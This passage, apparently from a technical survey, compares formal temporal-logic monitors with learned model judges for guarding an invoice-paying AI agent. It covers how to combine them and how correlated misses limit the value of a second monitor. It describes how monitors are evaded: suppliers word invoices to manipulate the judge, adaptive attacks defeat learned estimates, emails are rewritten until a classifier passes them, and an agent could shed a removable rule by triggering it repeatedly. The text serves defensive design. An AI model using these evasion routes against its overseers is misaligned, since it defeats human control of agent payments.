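Supporters of learned monitors can point to cases that the register rule doesn't cover. Suppose a registered supplier sends the same invoice twice under different numbers, or adds a late fee that the contract doesn't allow. In either case the money goes to account A, so the payments satisfy the formula. A model that reads the invoices might detect the problem even if nobody had anticipated it. The low detection rate of general temporal rules on R-Judge supports this argument.

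Further formal rules, such as a limit on payments for the same delivery, would handle these two cases but not the next one. A better argument for formal monitors is that the model reads text written by the supplier, who can word it to get the late fee paid. The absence of an alarm from the model is therefore weak evidence that a payment is proper, though its alarms are still useful.

The payment to B is the strongest case for formal monitors. Comparing the account with the register gives the correct answer every time, regardless of what the email says or how long the conversation gets. A learned monitor would estimate the answer instead, and would use more compute. The adaptive attacks on GPT-5.3 show that such estimates can fail when someone is trying to defeat them.

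The judges in these comparisons were at an artificial disadvantage because Alamdari and colleagues gave them no tools. A capable model could write a short program to search the log instead of reading it, and newer models may do better even without tools. But a program that checks the order of events is a formal monitor, even if a model wrote it, and a company would benefit from reviewing that program once and reusing it.

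The case for formal monitors is stronger when rules concern named tools and recorded values. A model has to judge what text means and what a vague request covers, even when a formal monitor is used, so the practical choice is how much should depend on that judgement.

### Combining them

TRAC and MENTOR combine formal monitors with learned models by having a model supply facts and a program check the sequence. Pitis and colleagues suggest that VFM could serve as a fast labeller for TRAC because it can check many facts at each step.

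The monitors can also work side by side, with the application allowing a call only if both permit it:

$$allow(c)=formal(c)\land learned(c)$$

The formal guarantee then holds even if the learned monitor makes a mistake. A mistaken or manipulated model can block a legitimate payment, but it can't release one that the register rule forbids. If a company instead lets the model overrule formal blocks to reduce false alarms, it loses the guarantee, because an attacker only has to manipulate the model.

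Using a fast monitor to direct a slow one can improve accuracy as well as speed. On DynaBench, Gemma-4-26B scored 0.922 with all the rules and 0.946 with only the three that VFM ranked most likely to be violated. Sending Gemma only the cases where VFM has low confidence would use less compute, but it would have recovered few of the missed violations in the insurance calls, because VFM's confidence was usually high when it was wrong.

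Models can also help a formal monitor act before a violation. An extended version of TRAC samples what an agent might do over the next three steps and checks each possibility against the formula. If the risk of a violation is too high, TRAC reminds the agent of the rule, tries other outputs or switches to a more cautious model. For every agent that Alamdari and colleagues tested, at least one of these responses reduced violations.

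In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), a language model studies an agent's finished runs and proposes temporal-logic rules, which a program enforces in later runs. One rule for the game Minecraft forbids making a wooden pickaxe if the agent already has one. On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard increased the completion rate by 25% over the same planner alone. LogicGuard also removes a rule that the agent triggers too often, which makes sense for a mistaken rule about efficiency. If the register rule were removable, however, an agent could get rid of it by repeatedly trying to pay B, so a company should let the program drop only rules that the model wrote.

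### When does a second monitor help?

Suppose two monitors miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, and with a correlation of 1 the second monitor catches nothing the first missed. If either monitor can block a call and each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless calls, together they can wrongly block up to 4%. When the two monitors miss mostly the same attacks, the harm from the second monitor's false alarms can therefore outweigh the benefit of the extra attacks it catches.

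A company can measure how often both monitors miss the same attack by running them on the same set of labelled attacks. If each misses 10 of 100 and their misses are independent, about one attack should get past both. If six get past both, the second monitor catches only four of the ten that the first missed.

Two monitors are likely to fail on the same inputs when they share a model, training data or labels. Kariyappa and Suh's two monitors check different stages of a response, which makes shared errors less likely, but both use the agent's own model and may misread the same sentence. A text classifier and a check on the account number have much less in common, though both fail if the application doesn't report a payment tool's calls.

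Overlap on recorded attacks is also a poor guide to what happens when an attacker adapts. If an attacker rewrites an email until one classifier accepts it, a second classifier may well accept it too, even if the two made different mistakes on older emails. Rewriting the email doesn't change the register, however. For the invoice agent, a learned monitor is therefore best paired with a check whose inputs the attacker can't write.
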